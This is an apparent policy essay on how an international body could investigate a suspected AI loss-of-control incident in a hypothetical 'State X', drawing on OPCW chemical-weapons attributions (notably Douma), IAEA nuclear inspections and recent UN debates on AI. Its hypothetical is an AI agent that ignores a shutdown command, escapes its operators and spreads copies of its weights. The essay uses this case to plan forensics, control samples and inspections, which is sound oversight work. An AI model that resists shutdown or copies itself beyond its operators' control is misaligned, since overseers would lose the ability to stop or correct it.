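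Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones. Governments disagreed more about whether the panel should be independent of them. Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, says those countries wanted governments to have a loose way to guide the panel, while richer countries opposed any such arrangement.

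Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that outsiders cannot check how independent the panel is. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not disclose how much each had given or on what conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. Its secretariat is based in a UN office that has its own policy goals. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

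They also criticize the panel for relying heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. This criticism would matter more in an investigation. In State X, the company under suspicion might hold the only complete logs, and investigators would have to decide how far to trust those logs.

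### What governments have been willing to discuss

On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). France convened the meeting, and the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

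Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn one another. Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closest to proposing inspection, asking for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier AI.

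Governments at the UN Security Council disagreed about how far AI controls should be international. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the meeting, describes France's call for common rules and stronger safeguards under the UN. Russia's delegate said that states should decide on controls at the national level, and the American delegate said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared governance.

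Given the US and Russian positions, the Council is unlikely to create a standing inspectorate for AI. But Russia voted for the Mechanism in 2015, so the Council might still agree to investigate one incident in a country that no permanent member wants to protect.

Outside the Council, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". An alert would help other governments notice a crisis in State X sooner, but only if X had signed and chose to send one, and it would not give anyone the right to investigate.

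That same month, Guterres called for something more ambitious, a framework with independent oversight. Oversight can mean anything from reading companies' safety reports to sending inspectors into a data centre, so governments would have to agree on which they meant and who could order it.

### Attribution bodies outside the UN

People who study cyberattacks have been trying for over a decade to design an attribution body that no single government could block. The Atlantic Council's 2014 proposal left governments in charge: coalitions of states would begin by investigating attacks together and gradually develop into a permanent council that could attribute attacks, recommend ways to calm a dispute or refer it to another body. Officials and experts at workshops held by Shany and Schmitt found the plan short on detail and some of its follow-up powers too ambitious. They also worried that a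 council of states would become politicised.

Microsoft's 2016 plan called for public and private experts to investigate certain attacks, publish only some of their findings, and review attributions that others had made. Governments may have been reluctant to let private organisations help decide whether a state was responsible, and some people distrusted Microsoft's motives. In 2017, RAND proposed a consortium of private experts with no government members. The consortium would choose its own cases and leave any response to others. This would free it from vetoes, but governments would have little influence over its mandate or methods, and they could already buy similar investigations from security firms.

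Private experts could start investigating the State X intrusions the same day, without waiting for a vote. But they would have only the victims' records and public information. Many of the people who understand frontier AI best also work for competitors of X's companies, so X could dismiss their findings as an attack by a rival.

Shany and Schmitt propose an independent international body, similar to the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, that would work alongside national agencies. They expect its users to be countries that can't investigate for themselves, groups of states that want to make an accusation together, and organisations such as the European Union, whose cyber sanctions may have to survive a court challenge. They leave some of the hardest choices for later research, including who could trigger an investigation and whether the accused could contest the evidence. The Syrian case suggests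 that the question of who can trigger an investigation is too important to leave until last.

They also presume that other governments would see a well-designed body as impartial. Russia never saw the OPCW's team that way. The team's findings may have done more to persuade governments that had not taken sides, but the votes are hard to interpret. Twenty-four states opposed giving the OPCW the task in 2018. Only 15 opposed punishing Syria in 2021, but another 34 abstained.

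### Why investigators should not choose the response

The OPCW's attribution team reports who carried out an attack. The Executive Council and the Conference, which consist of governments, then decide whether a state has broken the treaty and what to do about it.

A similar division would protect the finding on State X. If a finding of "loss of control" automatically triggered sanctions, or an attack on X's data centres, investigators might hesitate to make it even when the evidence was good. Governments that opposed the sanctions would also have a strong reason to dispute the evidence. And the right response depends on matters AI investigators know little about, such as whether X's neighbours could manage without its electricity exports.

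The drawback is that governments can ignore a finding, as Russia and China did in February 2017 when they vetoed the sanctions. They can also act before a finding is made. Two days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States struck a Syrian airbase while elected members of the Security Council were still trying to broker a compromise resolution. A year later, the United States, Britain and France launched strikes as the OPCW's fact-finders were preparing to enter Douma.

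A mandate can't stop a powerful state from doing this to X, but it can require the political body to meet within a fixed number of days of receiving a report, so that the body can't leave the finding unread.

### What followed the findings on Syria

In April 2020, the OPCW's team identified the Syrian Air Force as responsible for chemical attacks. The Executive Council responded three months later, on 9 July, giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the attacks, disclose any chemical weapons it still had and correct its original declaration. Twenty-nine members voted in favour, three voted against and nine abstained. The treaty requires two-thirds of all 41 members, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against, and the decision passed with one vote to spare. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Syria met none of these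 demands by the deadline.

In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, the Oman Observer reported. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. It remained a member, could still attend meetings and still had to meet all its obligations, including accepting inspections. According to Newsday, no member state had ever received such a penalty.

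The Conference could have gone somewhat further. Serbin explains that it can recommend collective measures, such as a partial break in economic relations, and refer grave cases to the Security Council or the General Assembly. Its recommendations aren't binding, and the treaty gives no authority to use force. The OPCW's members had found a way around Russia's veto to get a finding, but mandatory sanctions would still have needed the Security Council, where Russia could block them.

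The suspension did not get the Assad government to cooperate before it fell in December 2024. The findings were still of some use in the meantime, because the OPCW kept its evidence and made it available to UN investigators preparing criminal cases. Abdulghany emphasises that Syria's return to full rights does not affect anyone's criminal responsibility.

Lifting the penalty was awkward, too. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) recalls that the suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every required measure. In November 2025, the Conference allowed the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights on the basis of its progress instead. At the end of June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised about Syria's weapons programme were still unresolved, but the Council restored Syria's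 rights by consensus on 9 July. Qatar proposed the decision, which had 66 co-sponsors according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

Sanctions on State X could face the same difficulty in a worse form. If they lasted until X proved that no copy of its AI was running anywhere, they might never end, because nobody can prove that. X would have more reason to cooperate if governments tied sanctions relief to steps that inspectors could observe, such as handing over the logs and restarting the system under supervision.

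## Choosing the team and protecting the evidence: how the OPCW investigated Douma

Once a political body has ordered an investigation, the investigators need a finding that can withstand a powerful government's attempts to discredit it. The OPCW needed such a finding after the 2018 attack on Douma, a town near Damascus. The work took almost five years. Syria kept the attribution team out, and two former OPCW inspectors said publicly that the organisation had got the case wrong.

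### The attack and the first visit

By April 2018, Douma was the last rebel-held part of the besieged eastern Ghouta district. Talks broke down on 6 April and heavy bombing resumed. The next evening, reports spread of a chemical attack on two apartment buildings. At one, which investigators called Location 2, a yellow gas cylinder lay on a rooftop balcony and dozens of people were dead on the floors below. At the other, Location 4, a similar cylinder lay on a bed, a few steps from a hole in the ceiling. The rebels negotiated their surrender the following morning.

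The surrender put the accused government and its ally, Russia, in charge of the scene. Russian officers visited Location 2 on 9 April, and Russia's defence ministry announced that it had found no sign of chemical weapons. Russian military police were guarding both buildings when the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reached them on 21 and 25 April, 14 and 18 days after the attack.

Chlorine gas disappears within hours, so the inspectors collected materials it might have reacted with, such as wood, concrete, fabric and paint. Syria also asked them to visit a warehouse where it suspected rebels had made chemical weapons. There they found chemicals for making explosives, but nothing that pointed to chemical weapons.

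The Mission reported on 1 March 2019 that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It thought it "possible" that the gas came from the two cylinders.

### What the attribution team collected

The attribution team investigated Douma from January 2021 to December 2022. In its report of 27 January 2023, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had flown from Dumayr airbase, under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit, and dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023). The cylinder at Location 2 burst and killed 43 people, whom the team could name.

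The team gathered 27 witness statements and took 39 more from earlier inquiries. Only five of the 66 came from women, although more women than men had died. The team also had satellite images, flight observations, authenticated videos, data on 70 environmental and biomedical samples, and two computer models of how the gas spread. One expert simulated almost 80,000 ways the cylinders could have fallen.

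The team brought in ten outside experts from three regions of the world. Several had never worked on Douma, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. The toxicologist received anonymised accounts from 55 people. One of the three munitions specialists worked separately from the other two. Two institutes dropped cylinders in tests.

### How the team tested the rival explanations

Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and the White Helmets, a rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. The team developed four scenarios: someone had brought chemical weapons to the buildings and used them there, an aircraft had dropped them, someone had launched or spread them in another way, or there had been no chemical attack and someone had planted chemicals later. For each, it considered whether a chain of command or a rogue unit was responsible.

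Household bleach was the most plausible way to fake the chemical evidence. Both bleach and chlorine gas leave chlorinated compounds behind, so the team's chemist looked for compounds that bleach isn't known to produce. Phenols, a group of compounds in the concrete, pick up chlorine atoms one at a time. Bleach can add up to three, but a fourth, which makes tetrachlorophenol, takes concentrated chlorine gas. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the cylinder at Location 2, and on a pillow cover and in paint at Location 4.

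Some pesticides also contain tetrachlorophenol, but only as a minor ingredient of pentachlorophenol, which was absent from the samples. The most heavily chlorinated compounds were near the cylinder at Location 2. Concrete from across the street contained only weakly chlorinated compounds, and a control sample from 20 metres away had no reportable amount of either kind.

The evidence in conifer wood was even harder to fake. Pieces from the basement of one building and the bed in the other contained trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, a combination that chlorine gas can produce on its own. Scientists did not generally know about this signature until after the attack. Anyone staging the scene would have had to plant both chemicals in whichever pieces of wood the inspectors happened to take, with no reason to think they would look for them.

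The team also considered whether rebels had brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere. Verified footage showed no wounds from blows, bullets or shrapnel. The stiffness of the bodies in the early hours of 8 April meant the victims had died at most 9 to 16 hours earlier. The gas models helped explain why so many had died on the stairs. Chlorine is heavier than air, so residents had learned to go upstairs in a chemical attack, but this time the gas came from the roof. It would have cut off escape from the third floor in about 20 seconds.

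The team estimated that each cylinder weighed nearly 300 kilograms with its metal frame. A cylinder would have had to hit the concrete roof at Location 4 at 50 metres per second or more to break through it. The only taller building close enough stood about 15 metres higher, and in tests a cylinder dropped from 16 metres did not go through. The cylinders had no rocket motors, and an aeroplane would have been flying too fast to cause that pattern of damage. The team considered it highly unlikely that people had carried the cylinders upstairs, because this would not explain the damage to the cylinders.

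The 80,000 simulations show only that a low-flying helicopter could have caused the damage, not that one did, because the expert was looking for starting conditions that would reproduce it. Small changes in those conditions also mattered a great deal. Tilting the cylinder at 105 degrees instead of 101 when it left the helicopter was enough to make it land nose-first instead of flat.

Russia objected that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, but the team put the drop height at Location 4 between about 140 and 1,000 metres. The team's first report had suggested that helicopters would fly at about 4,000 metres to reduce the risk from ground fire. The team replied that the earlier case was in daylight, while this flight was after sunset.

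The last step was to identify the air force. Observers recorded at least five Mi-8/17 helicopters over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38, and their timing matched take-offs from Dumayr, but Russia also flew this type in Syria. The team had no conclusive evidence that the helicopters belonged to anyone but Syria, and it had already linked Syrian helicopters to similar cylinders in two other attacks. This step is the weakest part of the case because it rests partly on an absence of evidence. Official flight records might have shown whose helicopters they were, but neither government supplied them.

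### What Syria withheld and what the team left open

Syria refused to let the attribution team visit the buildings. In December 2021 the team offered to meet Syrian officials anywhere they liked, but never received an answer. Russia answered a similar request, but only to repeat its claim that the team had no legal basis.

Syria had also taken the cylinders away, saying in May 2018 that it needed them for its own investigation. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an air attack on a military site had destroyed them, although OPCW inspectors had last seen them at a different site. Syria never shared the results of its investigation.

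Oñate (2023), the head of the team, said in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* that the team had drawn no inference from Syria's lack of cooperation. The same restraint would make sense with State X, which might refuse entry to a data centre to protect military secrets unrelated to the intrusions.

The team also left questions open where it lacked evidence. It could not tell whether one helicopter or two had dropped the cylinders. At least two sources described officers at Dumayr discussing chlorine munitions that evening and named the general who had asked for them. The team considered this information credible but could not corroborate it, so the team did not rely on it and reached no conclusion about who gave the order.

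### How the OPCW protects a sample

Inspectors seal and label each sample, and every later holder records receiving it. At the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, staff check the seals and split the sample into portions. They pack these with control samples, some containing a known chemical and others clean. Two outside laboratories then analyse the portions and the controls. If a laboratory reports a chemical in a clean control, something has contaminated its work, and if it misses the known chemical, its method isn't sensitive enough.

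Only *designated laboratories* can do this work. They must pass the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which they analyse prepared samples without knowing what is in them. To keep its status, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in its last three tests, and the OPCW publishes the results.

The attribution team stores digital files on a network with no outside connection. Its case system logs every action in a record that users can't alter or delete.

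One important sample, the concrete from Location 2 that contained tetrachlorophenol, was not under this protection from the start. A third party collected it the day after the attack, and the team had to reconstruct who had held it before it reached a designated laboratory on 24 July 2018. A sceptic could reasonably give it less weight, but the same compound was in the pillow cover and paint that the OPCW's own inspectors collected from Location 4.

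The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by a working group of 17 experts, explains that identifying a nerve agent usually gives a yes-or-no answer, which laboratories confirm with two independent methods. Laboratories can determine how someone made the agent, or whether two samples came from the same batch, only with a degree of confidence, and the OPCW still has no agreed criteria for reporting such results. For a proposed database of telltale impurities, the group suggests marking a result "presumptive" if it comes from one laboratory and "confirmed" if from two or more.

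The group also wants investigators to tell laboratories more about each case, so that the laboratories don't waste time on questions others have already answered. But a chemist who knows which answer investigators expect may be more likely to find it. As a compromise, investigators could give experts the question and the data they need but withhold whatever could bias them, as with the Douma toxicologist's anonymised files.

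### The dissenting inspectors

The best-known critics of the Douma findings came from inside the OPCW. Ian Henderson, an engineer and experienced inspector, had helped the Fact-Finding Mission in Syria. His "Engineering Assessment", which leaked in May 2019, found a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that they had come from aircraft. In his simulations, a cylinder falling from 500 metres or more went right through the roof at Location 2, but the real one had not, so he concluded that someone had probably put it in an existing crater. At Location 4, he could not work out how the damaged cylinder had fitted through the hole with its valve intact, or how it had bounced onto a bed.

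In an internal email from June 2018, which WikiLeaks later published, Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the Mission, complained that managers had edited a draft report in a way that misrepresented the evidence. He wrote that the chlorinated compounds were mostly present only in traces, as low as one or two parts per billion. Leaked minutes showed that toxicologists had told OPCW staff that same month that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. In January 2020 Henderson told an informal meeting of Security Council members that only one member of the team that wrote the final report had been to Douma. The critics' main complaint was that the OPCW had replaced a divided team and then kept that team's doubts from the public. José Bustani, the organisation's first Director-General, supported their call for a hearing.

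The OPCW's first reply was mostly about Henderson and Whelan themselves. In February 2020 an inquiry found that both had broken their duty of confidentiality. According to the inquiry, Henderson had never been a member of the Mission and had not seen all its evidence, and Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. This may explain why they reached different conclusions, but it doesn't show that their arguments were wrong.

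The OPCW team answered Henderson's arguments in its 2023 report. It reasoned that if a fall from 500 metres would have sent the cylinder through the roof, this showed only that the helicopter had flown lower, and that Henderson had not justified his minimum height. At Location 4 the hole was 166 centimetres long, and the experts estimated that the cylinder and its crumpled frame measured about 150 centimetres. They called the bounce onto the bed "conceivable" and described how it could have happened.

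The reply about the height is convincing. The explanation of the bounce is only plausible, and nobody can test it on the cylinders now. The new chemical analysis partly answers Whelan, because it depends more on which compounds had formed than on their quantities. The new toxicologist disagreed with the earlier ones about the symptoms. The team also relied on three expert reports that the Mission had commissioned and the OPCW has never published, so outsiders can't check them against Henderson's work. Overall, the evidence for an air drop is much stronger than the evidence for staging, and anyone who argues for staging would still have to explain the wood and the tetrachlorophenol.

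The delay in answering Henderson's paper did a lot of avoidable damage. The Director-General had treated the paper as a matter for the future attribution team because it dealt with how the cylinders had arrived. More than three and a half years passed between the leak and a technical answer, during which Russia could present the paper as suppressed evidence.

An AI investigation should expect at least as much disagreement, because its methods are newer. Any investigator should be able to file a signed dissent stating the evidence they saw and the finding they reject. Someone outside the team's chain of command should answer it in writing, and both documents, with secrets removed, should be published with the final report. If a dissent falls outside the team's mandate, the report should say so and name the body that will deal with it. Publishing dissents would give critics of the State X finding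 more material to quote, but readers would be able to check the reply.

### What has emerged since Assad fell

Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW has resumed inspections in Syria and confirmed that the country has destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such effort since 2014. Syria has also handed over about 100,000 documents on the old chemical weapons programme, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the country's cooperation in November. The last two articles come from Syria's state news agency, and the new government has an interest in looking cooperative and discrediting the old one.

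The undeclared bombs make the Assad government's other denials less credible, but they are weak evidence about Douma, where the weapons were industrial chlorine cylinders. The documents could be much better evidence, especially if they include flight orders from Dumayr, requests for chlorine or the results of Syria's own investigation. Investigators would have to authenticate them as carefully as any others, because they come from Assad's enemies.

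Witnesses can also speak more freely. The attribution team had received reports of threats against medical staff. In early 2025, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that the Assad government had pressured them into denying the attack. Their accounts undermine some of the testimony Syria and Russia relied on but don't establish who was flying the helicopter.

The team has issued two more reports since its Douma report, one in February 2024 and one in early 2026. The first blamed Islamic State for a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea, so the team does not always blame Syria's government. The new evidence so far supports the broader account that the government hid chemical weapons and intimidated witnesses, but it has not independently confirmed the chain of events at Douma.

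### The same safeguards for AI evidence

Files are easier to protect than physical samples such as concrete. Investigators can compute a *hash* of a file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. If they hash State X's logs and weights in front of its officials, and both sides keep the list of codes, anyone can check years later that a copy is identical to what the team received. Copying a file also leaves the original intact. If investigators could have copied the Douma cylinders in the same way, they could have continued the analysis after Syria lost the originals. But a hash can only reveal changes made after it is computed, not those that X's engineers or the AI made earlier.

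At least two laboratories should then analyse the copies separately. The body could send each laboratory State X's logs along with two control sets, one from an agent that followed its operator's orders and one from a staged incident in which an agent ignored a shutdown command. The body should not rely on a laboratory's findings about State X if that laboratory finds a loss of control in the first set or misses it in the second. The OPCW group's labels would also work here, and a result would stay "presumptive" until a second laboratory had reached it.

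The weights need different treatment. The same model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the laboratories would have to agree in advance on the settings and the number of runs, and compare how often a behaviour appears. Each copy of the weights could also be stolen. Sending copies of a model that may have escaped its operators to laboratories in three countries would be reckless, so it would be safer for the laboratories to take turns testing it at one secure site.

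Laboratories would also need proficiency tests before any crisis. The organisers could stage several intrusions, some by an agent acting without instructions, some by an agent under a person's direction and some by an agent hijacked by an outsider. Each laboratory would have to identify which was which from the records, and the body would publish each laboratory's score by name. The tests would need replacing at least once a year because models change so quickly. They should also be compulsory, because few laboratories took part when the OPCW once added an optional forensic sample to its regular tests.

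Good tests need realistic examples, but those who have them may not want to share them. The OPCW group found that governments were reluctant to contribute data on nerve agents, partly because it might reveal which laboratory had made a sample and how. AI companies are likely to be similarly reluctant to share records of their own agents misbehaving. The group suggested having a trusted custodian remove identifying details. This could work for both kinds of data, although a company's engineers might still recognise a competitor's model from its style.

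### Who should be on the team

An investigation of State X would need a wider range of skills than most AI companies or police forces have in one place.

| Task | Expertise needed |
|---|---|
| Copy servers and logs without altering them | Digital forensics |
| Trace the intrusions through networks in several countries | Cybersecurity incident response |
| Read transcripts and test the model's behaviour | AI evaluation and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings |
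| Work out what was running and where | Data centre and cloud engineering |
| Establish who tried to stop the system, and how | Interviewing, X's language, knowledge of its government and army |
| Judge the damage and the risk of a shutdown | Hospital, banking and power-grid engineering |
| Keep the work within the mandate and the evidence usable in court | International law and evidence management |

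Cybersecurity and digital forensics specialists are fairly easy to find outside the big AI companies, but far fewer people have trained or closely tested the most advanced models. Most of those people work for a few American and Chinese companies or for government institutes. Many own shares in their employer, and X would probably object even to people who had recently left a competitor.

The OPCW, too, has always had to rely on experts with ties to governments. Several of the laboratories that do its work belong to defence ministries or serve them. To limit bias, it splits samples between laboratories, hides control samples among the real ones and publishes the laboratories' test scores. The attribution team also included staff from all five of the OPCW's regional groups. An AI body could assign the same logs to one laboratory in a country allied with X, one in a rival country and one in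 a country close to neither. If all three agreed, X would find it hard to dismiss the result as a plot by its rivals. If they split along political lines, other governments would at least know how far to trust the findings.

Individual investigators need stricter rules, because one person can't keep conflicting roles separate. They should publish their employers, shareholdings and research funding from the past few years, which the UN's scientific panel on AI has been criticised for not doing. Nobody should work on a case that involves their current employer or its direct competitor. Banning everyone who has ever worked for a leading AI company would probably leave the team unable to interpret the evidence. It would be better to let these people explain how a system works and have colleagues with nothing to gain from the findings decide them.

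In the long run, the body could train its own experts. It could recruit from universities and from countries without a leading AI company, pay well enough to keep people, and give them regular practice on recent models, even in years without an investigation. Someone who last tested a frontier model two years ago would struggle to recognise what State X was running.

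## Getting into the sites and records: lessons from the IAEA

Even a well-chosen team can do little if State X keeps it away from the machines, the logs and the people who ran them. The IAEA has long experience of getting inspectors into places that governments would rather keep closed. It has three levels of access, and governments have resisted all three.

### Declared sites, the Additional Protocol and special inspections

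Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement covering all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the operator's accounts and check the buildings against their designs, but they mostly visit places the state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq did secret weapons work at Tuwaitha, on the same site as reactors that inspectors regularly visited.

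The agency responded in 1997 with the *Additional Protocol*, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must also declare things like uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places and swab surfaces for particles. They usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. But the protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency can't give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

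If a state's information and explanations don't settle a question, the agency can request a *special inspection*, which may cover places the state never declared. The state can dispute the request, but once the IAEA's Board of Governors decides that access is essential and urgent, the state has a legal duty to allow it. If the state still refuses, the Board can't force entry and can only report the refusal to the UN Security Council. The agency has rarely used this power. In 1992 Romania's new government itself asked for a special inspection, to reveal plutonium work its predecessor had hidden, and in 1993 North Korea refused one.

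All of these powers depend on agreements that states signed before anyone accused them of anything, and State X has signed no such agreement for AI.

### North Korea: a false declaration and a refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and swabbed the equipment.

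The inspectors could use the samples to work out when plutonium had been separated. One form of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date. They found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also didn't match the plutonium that North Korea had shown them, which suggested that there was more they hadn't seen.

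To find out how much, the inspectors wanted to see two undeclared sites near Yongbyon that appeared to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, and the Board looked at American satellite photographs that suggested North Korea had disguised one of the sites. North Korea replied that both were ordinary military sites. When the Board gave North Korea a month to comply, the country announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Board reported this to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the inspectors never got into the two sites. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed most of the evidence of how it had run the reactor.

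The inspectors proved that the declaration was false, although they could not establish what had actually happened. They could do this because North Korea could not change the americium levels that dated its plutonium. People inspecting AI would have little dating evidence that reliable, since whoever runs a computer can usually change the dates in its logs. The closest equivalents are records that someone else keeps, such as an electricity company's meter readings, and even those are weaker evidence if the state owns the company.

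### Syria: one visit to a cleared site

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the same spot. The United States gave the IAEA its intelligence on the site only in April 2008, and Syria allowed inspectors one visit that June. They found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said these came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency considered this unlikely given the particles' composition and shape. Syria refused a second visit, as well as access to three other places that the agency suspected were connected to the site.

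In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. It relied on the particles, pictures of the building taken before the attack, the capacity of the cooling-water pumps and records of what Syria had bought. The Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and the Security Council took no action. Some governments had urged the agency to demand a special inspection, but it never did, perhaps because a second refusal, after North Korea's, would have further weakened its power to demand one.

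The answer became firmer only after the Assad government fell. Syria's new president granted unrestricted access in June 2025 (Arms Control Association, 2025), and samples from one of the three related places contained many uranium particles. Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) reports that the new government then told the agency about several tons of undeclared nuclear material. After visits in August 2026, the agency said it could establish that Syria had failed to report a reactor under construction (Liechtenstein, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described the reactor as nearly complete (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026).

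The IAEA's 2011 conclusion about Syria was right, and "very likely" was a fair description of the evidence. If State X wipes its servers before inspectors arrive, the inspectors will probably be unable to reach a conclusion stronger than "very likely". They may do worse, because a properly erased disk holds no recoverable data, whereas uranium remained in the soil after Syria bulldozed its site.

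### Iran: how inspectors lost track

In Iran, by contrast, the agency knew a great deal and then lost sight of most of it. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several places. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to go there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

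The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Under the agency's current rules, a state must hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a facility. Iran stopped following this rule in 2021. The older rule set the deadline at about 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, which left a government plenty of time to build in secret. A register of AI data centres would need the stricter deadline, because operators can quickly fill a finished building with chips.

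Inspectors later regained part of their access. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister met in Cairo and agreed on procedures for inspectors to return. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. By late February 2026, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant in early construction, but none of the bombed ones. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped.

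Since then, inspectors have got into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In June 2026 Grossi said inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). They had not happened by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

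The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of the same four countries, says the Board repeatedly delayed this step, which the agency's statute requires, to give Iran time to change course. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely.

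Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Grossi had already said in February that Iran can't make its cooperation depend on the removal of threats. He is right about the law, because the safeguards agreement remains in force, but the fear behind Iran's argument is reasonable.

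State X would have a similar fear, since a list of its data centres would also be a list of targets. Before asking for the list, the governments behind the mandate should promise in writing not to attack any site under inspection. Such a promise might not hold. The IAEA's member states declared that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities broke international law, but Iran's facilities were attacked decades later. Without a promise, though, X would have an easy excuse to keep the inspectors out.

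### Continuity of knowledge

IAEA inspectors measure a container once, seal it and point a camera at it so that they don't have to measure it again on every visit. The measurement still counts as long as the seal and the footage are intact. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*. If it is lost, the measurement no longer establishes what the container holds.

The agency aims to detect within a month if a state has diverted enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. It last had reliable information on Iran's stock in June 2025, when it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. Grossi has said the stock could be enough for ten bombs. The agency now can't say how much enriched uranium Iran has, what form it is in or where it is.

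To restore its knowledge, the agency would have to find every container and measure it again. If the total came out 30 kilograms short, the missing uranium might be under the rubble of a bombed plant, or somebody might have driven it away, and weighing the rest would not show which. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the material, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, are an even bigger problem. Since February 2021, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make them, so they would have to reconstruct years of production largely from Iran's own records.

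Chips in an AI inspection are like uranium in a nuclear one. Inspectors can count them again after a gap in monitoring, though some may have gone. Weights are much harder to account for, because if nobody watches the network for one weekend, inspectors may never again be able to say with confidence how many copies exist.

Inspectors who came to State X after the intrusions would have no earlier knowledge to build on. To prevent further loss of evidence, they would first seal equipment, put their own meters on the power and network cables, and copy the logs before the machines overwrote them. They could then vouch for what happened from that hour on, but they would depend on other people's records for anything earlier.

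### What AI inspectors would need to see

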